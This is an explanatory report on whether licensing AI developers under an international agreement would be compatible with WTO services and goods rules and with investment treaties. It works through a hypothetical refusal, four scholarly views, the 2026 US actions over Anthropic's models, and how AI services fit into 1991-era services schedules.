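# Compatibility of international AI developer licensing with trade and investment law

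## What an AI developer license is, and which trade and investment rules it meets

An AI developer license is official permission that an organization must hold before it develops or offers advanced AI. It resembles a banking license, which a company needs to operate at all, whatever products it sells. Some researchers want states to require such licenses jointly under an international agreement.

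That agreement would overlap with older treaties. Nearly all large economies belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised to treat one another's firms and products in certain ways. Regional trade agreements and more than two thousand investment treaties add to these promises. A state that refuses a license to a foreign developer may break one of them, depending on its reason for refusing, how the developer does business in the country, and which parts of its economy the state agreed to open.

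No international developer license exists yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international rules and finds that many existing efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. It also collects arguments for going further: harm from AI crosses borders, checking compliance requires cooperation because the chip supply chain is global, and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum, describes AI governance as fragmenting. Firmer plans, such as one for an International AI Organization, have not been implemented.

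### What the license attaches to

Governments can license several things besides developers, including AI chips and data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation on an AI chip. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new key. A data center permit covers a building and its equipment, regardless of whose models run there.

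A model license covers a single AI system, usually at the point of release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. The case for licensing development is that a model can be stolen or leaked before release, and that some developers may use a powerful model only in-house, for instance to create intellectual property that they sell. A developer license can cover both development and deployment, since a firm needs it before it trains any model.

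Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the best argument for basing the rules on the developer. They would cover firms whose annual spending on AI research or on compute, for example, passes a certain level. They criticize the usual trigger for AI rules, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from longer "thinking" during use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the California threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also find the operations awkward to count, and ask whether the total should include compute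 used to generate synthetic training data or wasted when a run fails and restarts.

Their argument concerns which firms the rules should cover, and they take no position on whether those firms should need permission to operate. A spending test could also miss a small firm that builds something dangerous cheaply. Most proposals for international agreements still start from the model rather than the firm. The compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, though many of the same proposals also place demands on the organization's security and governance. A real agreement would probably combine the two approaches, with a threshold deciding who needs a license and the license applying to the firm.

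Whether a state licenses chips, models or developers matters for trade and investment law. Chips are goods, so they fall under a different treaty. If a state refuses to license one model, the developer can still sell its others, but refusing to license the developer shuts it out of the whole market. The dispute is then about where the firm is incorporated, who owns it and which government has power over it.

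### How close national practice comes

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, US agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), read the order as stopping short of formal licensing and pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part.

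Ten days after the signing, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

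The government did not publish the order. Just Security judged in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) that it most likely rested on a 2018 export control statute, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

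In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In August he had written for the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that no single step amounts to licensing but the steps together do. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad launch. The government had meanwhile declined to publish the voluntary framework.

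Conner is persuasive about the pressure on developers, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 18 days will not treat the next request as optional. But this still falls short of a developer license. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the episode, in which Commerce withdrew a license requirement for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of two named models. Anthropic never lost its right to operate, and it kept selling its other models. The conditions it accepted are closer to a developer license, because they concern the company's conduct and apply to models it has not yet built.

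The order also stopped foreigners from receiving an American service, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of government measures, classifies it as an export ban. A state that denies a license to a foreign developer instead stops its own residents from receiving a foreign service, and WTO law protects foreign sellers far more than foreign customers. The US framework contains little on foreign sellers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and that the administration designed it around cooperation with developers, not with labs from adversarial nations.

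Two other American proposals focus on the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That article does not list a permit to operate among the duties. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory body, under consideration in the executive branch in 2026, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. If such a body could expel a member and so bar it from the business, membership would in effect be a developer license.

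China regulates the AI service more than the firm behind it. Its main instrument is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that needs a filing cannot lawfully serve the public without one, so an official who declines to accept it has much the same power as one who denies a permit. The measures do not apply to a company that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, whereas a true developer license would cover that company too.

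### The example: a developer from outside the agreement

Suppose State A applies an international AI agreement and requires every AI developer to hold a license. State C is not a party to the agreement. A developer from C has a subsidiary in A, with a data center and local customers. The developer also sells to customers in A over the internet, from servers in C. A refuses the developer a license.

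Suppose too that A and C are both WTO members and have an investment treaty with each other. Without those links, most of the legal questions would not arise, because a state owes treaty duties only to the treaty's other parties. Staying out of an AI agreement does not affect a state's WTO membership, so C keeps all its existing trade rights.

### What WTO members have promised

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so the developer cannot sue A there itself. C has to decide that the case is worth bringing.

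AI developers mostly sell remote access to models, which is a service, so the main relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods and would apply if A also blocked imports of chips or servers. According to the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022), GATS binds all WTO members and covers laws, regulations and individual administrative decisions at every level of government. It also covers private bodies that exercise delegated powers, so A could not escape its duties by handing the licensing to an industry association.

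GATS divides trade in services into four modes of supply, according to where the supplier and the customer are. The developer from C could use all four.

| Mode of supply | What it would mean for the developer from C |
|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Customers in A use a model that runs on servers in C |
| 2. Consumption abroad | Staff of a company from A use the service while they are in C |
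| 3. Commercial presence | The subsidiary in A serves customers from its local data center |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | Engineers from C travel to A to adapt a model for a customer |

The modes matter because members made separate commitments for each. A member may have opened a sector fully to online sales while keeping limits on foreign subsidiaries, or the reverse. Each member's schedule of commitments lists the service sectors it opens to foreigners and the terms on which it opens them. Most members based their schedules on a classification with 12 broad sectors and about 160 subsectors, which puts computer services under business services.

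Two of the main promises apply only in sectors that a member lists in its schedule. Under market access (Article XVI), the member promises not to impose certain kinds of limit listed in the article, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or on foreign shareholding. Under national treatment (Article XVII), it promises to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favorably than comparable domestic ones. A member can qualify either promise when it writes its schedule.

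Most-favored-nation treatment, in Article II, obliges a member to treat one country's services and suppliers no less favorably than those of any other country. It applies to nearly all service sectors, whether or not the member has scheduled them. So even if A never promised to open anything that resembles AI, C can object that developers from other countries get better treatment. Members could list exemptions, and according to the WTO more than 90 maintain some, mostly for sectors such as road transport and audiovisual services. But a member could list them only when the treaty took effect or when it joined, so A cannot simply add one for AI.

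National treatment and most-favored-nation treatment both depend on likeness, meaning that two suppliers or services are comparable enough for unequal treatment to count as discrimination. GATS also regulates how authorities handle applications. For instance, in scheduled sectors, A must tell an applicant its decision within a reasonable time.

GATS contains two kinds of exception that can excuse a breach of these promises. The general exceptions, in Article XIV, cover measures that a state needs for purposes such as public order, public morals or the protection of human life, provided that it does not apply them as arbitrary discrimination or as disguised protection for local firms. The security exception, in Article XIV bis, covers action that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. GATT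 has similar clauses. Some governments regard the security exception as self-judging, so that the state invoking it decides whether it applies, with little or no review by a tribunal.

### What investment treaties add

A bilateral investment treaty is an agreement in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. The developer from C has invested in a subsidiary and a data center in A, which are the kind of assets such treaties usually protect. The treaties would usually not protect a developer that sold over the internet from C and had built or bought nothing in A. Most of them protect existing investments but give no right to make new ones, so a developer that A shuts out after years of business there would have a stronger claim than one that A never admitted.

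Many of these treaties have their own versions of national treatment and most-favored-nation treatment. They also commonly require fair and equitable treatment, which bars arbitrary, discriminatory or procedurally unfair conduct, and they require compensation for expropriation. Compensation can also be due for indirect expropriation, where regulation destroys most of an investment's value but the owner keeps formal title.

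Anthropic's complaints of June 2026 are examples of the facts a developer might cite in a claim of unfair treatment. The company said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, that other developers' models had the same abilities, and that the process was neither transparent nor fair. Anthropic could not have used an investment treaty, because it was an American company facing its own government, but a foreign developer in the same position might be able to.

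Such a developer could sue the host state without its government's help, through investor-state arbitration. The case goes before an international tribunal, typically of three arbitrators whom the parties appoint for that one case, and the usual remedy is money. Many older investment treaties have no general exceptions like those in GATS, so A might have a good defense at the WTO but no matching clause in its treaty with C.

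### Three reasons for refusing

A might refuse the developer for any of three reasons.

In the first refusal, A denies the developer a license because C has not joined the AI agreement, regardless of the developer's own conduct. An identical firm from a member state could get a license, which makes this an obvious case for most-favored-nation treatment. A would answer that membership brings inspections, and that without them it cannot trust what a developer reports about its models. This defense is weaker if the developer offers to accept the same inspections.

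In the second, A fears that a rival government could control the firm, through share ownership or through laws that oblige a company to obey its home state. This concern could in principle also apply to a firm incorporated in A with foreign owners. The security exception is the natural defence for A to invoke. A would be acting on what a government could do, perhaps with no evidence that it has done anything, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether a tribunal may question A's judgment.

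In the third, the developer fails a safety evaluation that domestic firms also face. The test is the weak point in A's defence, although equal treatment makes this look like the easiest refusal to defend. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can significantly alter a system's results, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report an argument from the researcher Righetti that would help the developer. He argues that a model that shows no dangerous ability on a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that does show it is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A could avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on applicants, as the researchers Miotti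 and Wasil propose, and requiring positive evidence of safety from every developer, foreign or domestic. The developer from C would then have to show that A demanded more of it than of its local rivals, or that no applicant could meet the demand.

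## Four views on whether licensing is lawful

Because no international developer license exists yet, lawyers and researchers have mostly examined how trade law applies to similar schemes, such as a plan to certify whole countries or the European Union's AI Act. Some of them think existing law leaves enough room for rules like State A's, while others think such rules could fail at the WTO. The US government has long held that no tribunal may second-guess a state's security decisions. A fourth view is that investors' lawsuits and pressure from other governments are a greater threat to A than WTO law.

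### Existing law leaves room

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. The organization would certify countries, not firms or AI projects. Firms would deal with their national regulator, so countries with leading labs would not have to reveal those labs' secrets to an international body. The design borrows from international organizations for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

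Trade bans would be used to enforce certification. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. The organization could make these bans a condition of certification. A country that did not impose them would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments could not easily leave enforcement to others.

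WTO law exists largely to restrain such bans, so the proposal includes a short legal appendix. In it, Trager and colleagues call the controls "prima facie" compatible with trade law, meaning lawful at first sight. They begin with the general exceptions in GATT and GATS, and rely mainly on the protection of safety, life and health.

They next point out that the security exceptions in GATT, GATS and TRIPS, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, also cover action to meet a state's duties under the United Nations Charter. The appendix adds that a restriction can arguably target the way a product was made as well as the product itself. The legal case for the import ban depends on this point, because a car designed with uncertified AI may be identical to any other car.

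The third step concerns the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), a WTO treaty on product rules such as safety standards. It lets states set requirements for purposes such as national security and safety, and encourages them to base those requirements on international standards. The proposed organization could write the standards, which would make it harder to accuse any one country of favoring its own firms. But the agreement applies to goods, so it would help A more with imported robots than with a developer that sells access to a model over the internet.

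The last step is to test whether the controls are necessary. WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and how far the measure restricts trade, and they ask whether a milder measure was available. Trager and colleagues take the importance of the aim as given, and think it would justify severe restrictions. They say that how much the controls contribute, and whether there are milder alternatives, depends on how states design them. They conclude that the controls would probably pass the test if they reduced the risks from AI. As evidence that such a regime can work, they cite other industries. For instance, the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

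Most of this argument is about exceptions, and a state needs an exception only if it has broken a rule. "Prima facie compatible" therefore means something like "probably defensible". The appendix does not cover whether the bans would break a rule. For services, that depends partly on each country's schedule of commitments.

Certifying countries also differs from licensing firms. The proposal would exclude even a careful developer if its country is uncertified, much as in A's first refusal, which is based on C not having joined the agreement. A developer license could instead take account of the firm's own conduct and any inspections it accepts, which makes it easier to defend than a country-wide ban. If A imposes the ban, C can argue that A should have chosen individual licensing as the milder alternative.

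Chander (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, defends national AI rules on different grounds. He argues that governments should insist on "locally responsible" AI, because a system developed in one place may fail in another. His example is Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which at first failed to recognize kangaroos because of how they jump. He adds that companies have reasons to release AI too early and exaggerate its quality, and that individual users lack the data to check.

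Chander also answers an objection drawn from disputes over goods, where a country may have trouble justifying rules about how a product was made rather than about the product itself. He argues that services are different because customers often cannot judge a service's quality from the result. Governments therefore regulate the provider and its methods, often by requiring a professional license. By the same reasoning, A could examine how a developer trains and tests its models, even if the models' answers look fine.

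Chander tests his position on two imagined cases. In one, a country bars unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI, so it keeps out every foreign diagnostic system. A foreign firm argues that the country has opened its market for data processing, as at least 77 countries have. Chander thinks this argument would probably fail, because diagnosis is a health service and the firm would need a commitment on health services. The country could then keep its ban without justifying it.

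In the other case, a country forbids insurers to decide claims automatically. The complaint is stronger here because the country has opened its insurance market to foreign companies with a local presence. A complete ban might count as a quota of zero. It might also count as discrimination, because the country's own insurers hardly use AI and the rule falls mainly on foreign companies. The country could answer that letting a machine refuse someone's claim would offend human dignity. The other side could cite Germany, which allows automated decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals.

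Chander concludes that the current rules give no clear answers to such questions, and he does not say who would win. He warns governments that extra duties for foreign firms, or size thresholds that only foreign firms reach, will invite scrutiny. His argument best supports A in the third refusal, where the developer fails a safety evaluation that domestic firms also face. It gives little support to a refusal based only on the developer's home country.

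### Licensing is open to challenge

Those who see more legal risk have focused on the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate vulnerable people, and sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk, such as software for assessing students. It does not license developers, but a provider that fails the conditions can lose access to the EU market, so it raises many of the same legal questions.

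Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that the European Commission's 2021 draft could breach WTO law in some EU member states but not in others. Most member states have fully opened secondary education to foreign online suppliers, but four, including Finland, have made no commitment. If the conditions for student assessment software broke WTO law, Italy could therefore be in breach while Finland, applying the same regulation, was not. A group of countries that adopted one licensing system would face the same problem, because each has its own schedule of commitments.

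Soprana expected the EU to defend itself with the general exceptions but doubted it would succeed. A state relying on them must show both that its rule protects, for example, health, and that it applies the rule without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. By her account, no state that had relied on these exceptions in a GATS dispute had yet met the second requirement. She thought the security exception even less promising, because a race for leadership in AI is unlikely to count as an "emergency in international relations".

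She considers it uncertain whether an AI-powered service meets the legal test of likeness to a conventional one. If it does not, a state may treat the two differently, which could help regulators. This would be of little use to A, however, because the developer from C would compare itself with other AI developers that received a license.

Soprana returned to the subject after the EU adopted the Act. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examines the Act's outright prohibitions. She found "potential for conflict" with both treaties, because the bans may restrict market access and may discriminate between similar goods or services, but she did not call the Act unlawful. She also thinks WTO members need to adapt their rules to AI or clarify how the rules apply, but that the WTO's institutional troubles make this politically difficult.

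Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, stands between the two camps. He agrees that the EU's AI Act may break the market access promise if it keeps out AI services and the EU's schedule contains no such restriction. He also thinks the Act's purposes fit the general exceptions well, since WTO panels respect a country's own judgment about what to protect. Necessity is the hardest test to meet, because a rule that can keep a system off the market restricts trade severely and must contribute enough to its purpose to justify the restriction. He still concludes that one can regard the Act as consistent with WTO law.

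To reach that conclusion, Sekine assumes that the Act does not discriminate, because its text treats foreign and European providers alike. That assumption fits A's third refusal but not the first, which is based entirely on the developer's home country. He also thinks a state that regulates AI should not have to depend so heavily on exceptions in a 1994 treaty, and he would rather see countries write detailed AI rules into new trade and digital economy agreements.

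A license's exposure to legal challenge also depends on whether AI counts as a good or a service, since governments have generally opened trade in goods further than trade in services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying all generative AI as goods is untenable. Treating it as a service does not remove the conflict, because the article finds significant tensions between new national AI rules and both GATS and TRIPS. It calls on governments to work together to adapt the trading system.

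The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, raises a commercial version of the same concern in *Rules of the Road* (2023). It argues that AI developers need a global market to recover their large investments, and that conflicting national rules hurt small companies most. CCIA also suspects that some governments regulate AI partly to slow foreign competitors. It says the EU, which has few large AI companies of its own, appears to have designed its rules to blunt competition as well as to reduce social risks.

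CCIA's main legal argument concerns rules that never mention nationality. A government could set a threshold for computing power or training data that only foreign models reach, making it a "proxy for nationality". CCIA wants national treatment to rule out such a threshold unless the government can tie it to demonstrable risks in specific uses. Most proposals for international AI rules would fail that test as CCIA frames it, because they use compute to identify models that might be dangerous in many uses. A would reply that the danger of a general-purpose model does not come from any single use.

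The association also objects to forcing companies to disclose source code, and it prefers relying on existing regulators to writing general AI rules. It cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which by then had approved 178 applications for medical devices that use AI. C could argue on this basis that A should legally have regulated dangerous uses through its health or financial authorities and left the developer in business. But CCIA does not claim that all AI regulation breaks trade law. It accepts that exceptions in trade agreements give governments meaningful discretion, and it objects to rules that are arbitrary or favor local companies. A would meet much of that objection by granting and refusing licenses on the same terms for everyone.

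### Security decisions are for states alone

The US government considers the debate over exceptions and necessity irrelevant when a state acts for its security. Supporters of this view stress that the security exception covers action a state "considers necessary". The general exceptions cover only measures that are "necessary", so a panel decides whether a measure qualifies, whereas the security exception leaves that decision to the state.

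They also argue on political grounds that a state cannot let trade adjudicators decide whether a foreign government is a threat, because that is a question of sovereignty. Past practice gives this some support. Soprana recounts that after governments adopted GATT in 1947, they mostly handled security disputes through diplomacy and rarely invoked the exception because they feared abuse. When Nicaragua challenged American trade measures in the 1980s, the United States said it would never implement a ruling against it. It has kept to this position, including in its 2025 and 2026 proposals.

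On this reading, the second refusal is A's safest. A fears that a rival government could control the developer, and it would not have to prove that this has happened or that a milder measure would fail. It could perhaps defend the first refusal similarly, by declaring that it cannot accept AI from countries that allow no inspections. But C would have the same freedom and could shut out A's developers in return. Supporters can accept this, since they expect states to settle such conflicts by negotiation.

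A WTO panel rejected the US reading in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Soprana and Sekine both follow that panel when they doubt that AI rules qualify for the security exception. Trager and colleagues quote the same treaty words as the United States, but they treat the exception as one defense among several and do not discuss who ultimately decides whether it applies.

### Investor claims and political pressure matter more

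The fourth view is that A's lawyers should worry less about GATS and more about who might sue or retaliate. A company from C can bring an investment claim without its government's backing, which a WTO case would need. Governments that want to help their companies can also threaten tariffs or raise the matter in trade talks without waiting for a tribunal.

Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) report in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* that almost 95% of investment treaties promise fair and equitable treatment. Courts can generally enforce arbitral awards much as they would a domestic judgment. The authors predict more claims from technology companies as governments regulate AI and data more heavily. They think a foreign digital platform could challenge discriminatory licensing, among other measures, and they describe new duties as "fertile ground" for claims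 when a state introduces them quickly and aims them narrowly.

Their paper also gives reasons for doubt. Technology companies have brought few investment claims so far, most of them not about new regulation, and the finished cases have had mixed results. Companies tend to settle, partly because few want to sue the government of an important market. Lightfoot and colleagues expect claims to fail where a state restricts a technology for legitimate reasons, such as national security or protecting life, and follows a fair procedure. Two of the three authors work at Cooley, a law firm that could gain business from such disputes, so their forecast of growth deserves some caution.

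A claim can have an effect even if no tribunal hears it. In 2019, Uber gave Colombia formal notice of a dispute over an order against its service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, though possibly for other reasons.

Companies and their allies can also complain to their own government. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, told the US Trade Representative that the AI Act is one of several EU measures that hold back American exports and investment. It estimates that each measure imposes or will impose direct compliance costs of more than $100 million a year on major US technology firms. The Trade Representative can raise such a complaint in negotiations on behalf of the United States, whether or not the AI Act breaks WTO law.

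Neither work states the fourth view outright. Lightfoot and colleagues write about investment law and do not rank it against WTO law, while ICLE offers evidence for the part about political pressure. Supporting the claim that WTO law matters less would also require showing that governments rarely bring WTO cases over AI rules, or that losing one has minor consequences.

### Where the views part

The four views give different answers to eight questions:

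1. **Do A's services commitments cover AI developers?** CCIA expects existing commitments to cover most AI services. Soprana finds their classification uncertain, and Chander thinks that a promise about data processing may not open more specialized services.
2. **Is a license requirement a quota or a form of discrimination?** Sekine and Chander both think that shutting out an AI service could break the market access promise. Whether it also discriminates depends on which developers are alike.
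3. **What may the licensing authority demand from applicants?** Chander would let it look into how a company produces its service, while CCIA opposes compulsory disclosure of source code.
4. **Can a safety purpose justify the restriction?** Trager and colleagues think it probably can. Soprana expects governments to struggle.
5. **Can A judge its own security needs?** The US government says yes, and the 2019 panel said that tribunals may review at least part of the decision.
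6. **Could the developer win an investment treaty claim?** The fourth view depends on a credible threat of such claims, but a state with a sound reason and a fair procedure has a strong defense.
7. **Does an international AI agreement change the answer?** Trager and colleagues rely on internationally agreed standards to defend trade bans. C, however, has not joined the agreement behind them.
8. **What would a breach cost A?** If a WTO defeat costs little, A may accept one and keep its license, and the fourth view becomes more convincing.

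## Whether WTO services commitments cover AI developers

C can accuse A of breaking its market access or national treatment commitments only if A made them for the kind of service the developer sells. Under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services*, these are "Specific Commitments" that depend on A's schedule, whereas most-favored-nation treatment needs no schedule entry. A WTO panel therefore has to classify the service before it can judge most of the complaint. If no sector in A's schedule covers the service, C loses both the market access and national treatment claims, and the panel doesn't need to consider safety or security to decide them.

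Governments have already argued over whether WTO services commitments cover phone apps. In 2020 the Trump administration moved to stop people in the United States from downloading the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. China objected that the US schedule covered both apps, and named advertising, computer, telecommunications, audiovisual and entertainment services. It seems to have named five sectors as a precaution, since nobody could be sure which one a panel would accept. The trade lawyer Shin-yi Peng recounts the dispute in *Data-Driven Platform as Service* and asks whether old commitments still apply when technology changes.

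### Finding AI in a list from 1991

Most schedules classify services using a list that the GATT secretariat circulated in July 1991. The list draws on the United Nations' provisional Central Product Classification (CPC) from the same year, and many schedules give the CPC code beside each sector. Both are badly dated. Peng points out that they have entries for fax services but none that clearly fits a search engine.

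Division 84 of the code, computer and related services, contains consultancy on installing hardware (841), software implementation (842), data processing (843), database services (844), maintenance and repair (845) and other computer services (849). How well an AI developer fits these categories depends on what it sells.

The best example of C is an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends text or other data to a model on the developer's servers and gets the result back. This is data processing in the ordinary sense. The customer is also in effect renting time on the developer's computers, and the code lists "time-sharing services" under data processing.

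A chatbot runs on the same servers, so C would classify it the same way. A could reply that the user is really buying advice, a lesson or a picture. Under a footnote in the EU's schedule, when a computer service enables another service, such as accounting, medical care, education or audiovisual services, the other service "is not covered by CPC 84". Web hosting and application hosting remain computer services. So a company that offers tutoring with a rented model supplies education, while the developer that rents out the model supplies a computer service. The footnote is less helpful when the developer offers tutoring through its own chatbot, because one firm then supplies both services.

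Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the hardest case. A developer that lets customers download the weights processes no data for them. "Software implementation" covers work such as systems design and programming, so it fits adapting a model for a client better than supplying a finished file. Downloaded weights may not be a service at all, which matters for the goods rules discussed below.

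AI services could also be classified as telecommunications. The US schedule lists enhanced telecommunications services, which include computer applications that "provide the subscriber additional, different, or restructured information". That wording fairly describes a chatbot, although its drafters were thinking of services carried over telephone networks.

Commentators have had the same difficulty classifying Google since China blocked it. Peng lists six headings that they have argued for or against, including database services, data processing and advertising, and concludes that Google does not perfectly satisfy any of them. She also discusses how the EU's Court of Justice classified two platforms under EU law. It held that Uber supplies transport, because it has a decisive influence over the rides, but that Airbnb supplies an information service, because hosts and guests could manage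 without it. A WTO panel need not follow an EU court, but the comparison offers a workable test for AI. A developer that rents out a general model and lets customers decide what to build resembles Airbnb. If it sells a medical adviser under its own name and controls the answers, it is closer to Uber, and a panel might treat it as a supplier of health services.

Because A licenses developers rather than models, its refusal blocks the API as well as the medical chatbot. C therefore does not need to win every one of these arguments. It can base its complaint on the API even if medical chatbots fall outside A's schedule. A's legal position would be safer if it had refused permission only for the chatbot.

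### Old commitments and new technology

A might also object that nobody who negotiated its schedule had AI in mind. China made a similar argument about online music and lost.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it committed in its schedule to open "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies in joint ventures with Chinese partners. But Chinese rules barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music electronically, and the United States challenged them in *China—Publications and Audiovisual Products*. China argued that its commitment covered only physical recordings. It said that online music platforms had appeared in China only in the early 2000s and that members wanting access to a new market should negotiate for it.

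The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected this reading in a report adopted in January 2010. It found the words in the schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It reasoned that otherwise two members with identical entries could have different obligations because they had joined in different years. China had also relied on the principle that GATS opens markets gradually, through successive rounds of negotiation. The Appellate Body answered that this principle lets members choose how much to commit to in each round, but does not narrow the commitments they have already made.

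C would say that "data processing" is at least as generic as "sound recording". It could add that the panel in the earlier *US—Gambling* dispute read an unrestricted cross-border commitment to include supply over the internet.

A second Chinese case helps C with classification but also shows that winning on classification may achieve little. In *China—Electronic Payment Services* (2012), the United States challenged rules that favored China's domestic card network. China's schedule did not explicitly list the networks that authorize and settle card payments, but the panel placed them under "all payment and money transmission services", according to Mondaq's *WTO Panel Rules Against China in Dispute Over Electronic Payment Services*. The panel also treated them as one integrated service, although it could have split them into parts, as the American Society of International Law notes in *The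 WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant*. A panel could likewise treat a general AI subscription as a single computer service instead of dividing it into translation, tutoring and programming.

The United States still lost most of its market access claims, though it won several national treatment claims. Hoekman and Meagher, in *China–Electronic Payment Services*, report that the panel found China had made no market access commitment for cross-border supply. For foreign companies established in China, the United States failed to show that the rules created a monopoly or an exclusive supplier. C would therefore have to check A's entry for each mode of supply even after a panel had accepted C's classification.

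The case against applying old commitments to new services starts from the difference between a new service and a new way to deliver an existing one. A song is the same whether it comes on a disc or as a download, but a model that drafts contracts has no obvious equivalent among the computer services of 1991. Peng doubts that anyone can draw this line reliably, and worries that a generic entry could go on covering new services indefinitely. Taiwan, for instance, opened "cellular mobile phone services" in 2002 with second-generation networks in mind. Under the Appellate Body's reasoning, that commitment now covers 5G and whatever follows it.

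Negotiators may also have been generous because, in the early 1990s, they considered cross-border supply insignificant for most services. About 30% of members' market access commitments for cross-border supply have no limits, compared with 15% for commercial presence. A could say that it never knowingly agreed to let foreign companies run much of its economy's software from abroad.

These are weak grounds for reading the existing commitments narrowly, though they are good reasons to negotiate new ones. The Appellate Body rejected much the same argument from China. A could argue that this ruling is limited, because the Appellate Body thought China would have lost even on the 2001 meaning of the words, so the case did not depend on their meaning having changed. But data processing was an established business in 1991, and an API fits even the meaning the term had then. A would do better to argue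 that particular uses of AI belong to sectors it left closed than that AI is too new to belong to any sector.

### What the United States, the EU and China promised

In a services schedule, "None" means that the member places no limits on foreign suppliers, which is the strongest possible promise. "Unbound" means that the member has promised nothing. The table compares market access commitments in the computer entries of the *US services schedule*, the *European Union Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019) and the services schedule attached to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001).

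| Member | Sales over the internet from abroad | Sales through a local subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "None" for all computer services except airline reservation systems | "None", with the same exception |
| EU | "None" in nearly every member state | "None" in nearly every member state |
| China | "None" for software and data processing; no entry for database or "other" computer services | Joint ventures only for software services; "None" for data processing and time-sharing |

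The US entry would give C the easiest case. It covers the whole computer section of the 1991 list, including the residual category of other computer services, so C would not need to prove exactly where a chatbot belongs within that section. The telecommunications entry is equally open, so it would not matter which of the two covered a chatbot.

In the EU schedule, which covers 25 states including the United Kingdom, Malta made no commitment on computer services. Cyprus and Poland made none on "other computer services", and Austria made a commitment on only part of that category. Slovakia's entry is the closest to a developer license, stating that "license is required" for a local supplier of online information or data processing. A could cite this as proof that governments expected to keep licensing such firms. C could argue instead that a member wanting to require a license should have said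 so in its schedule, as Slovakia did.

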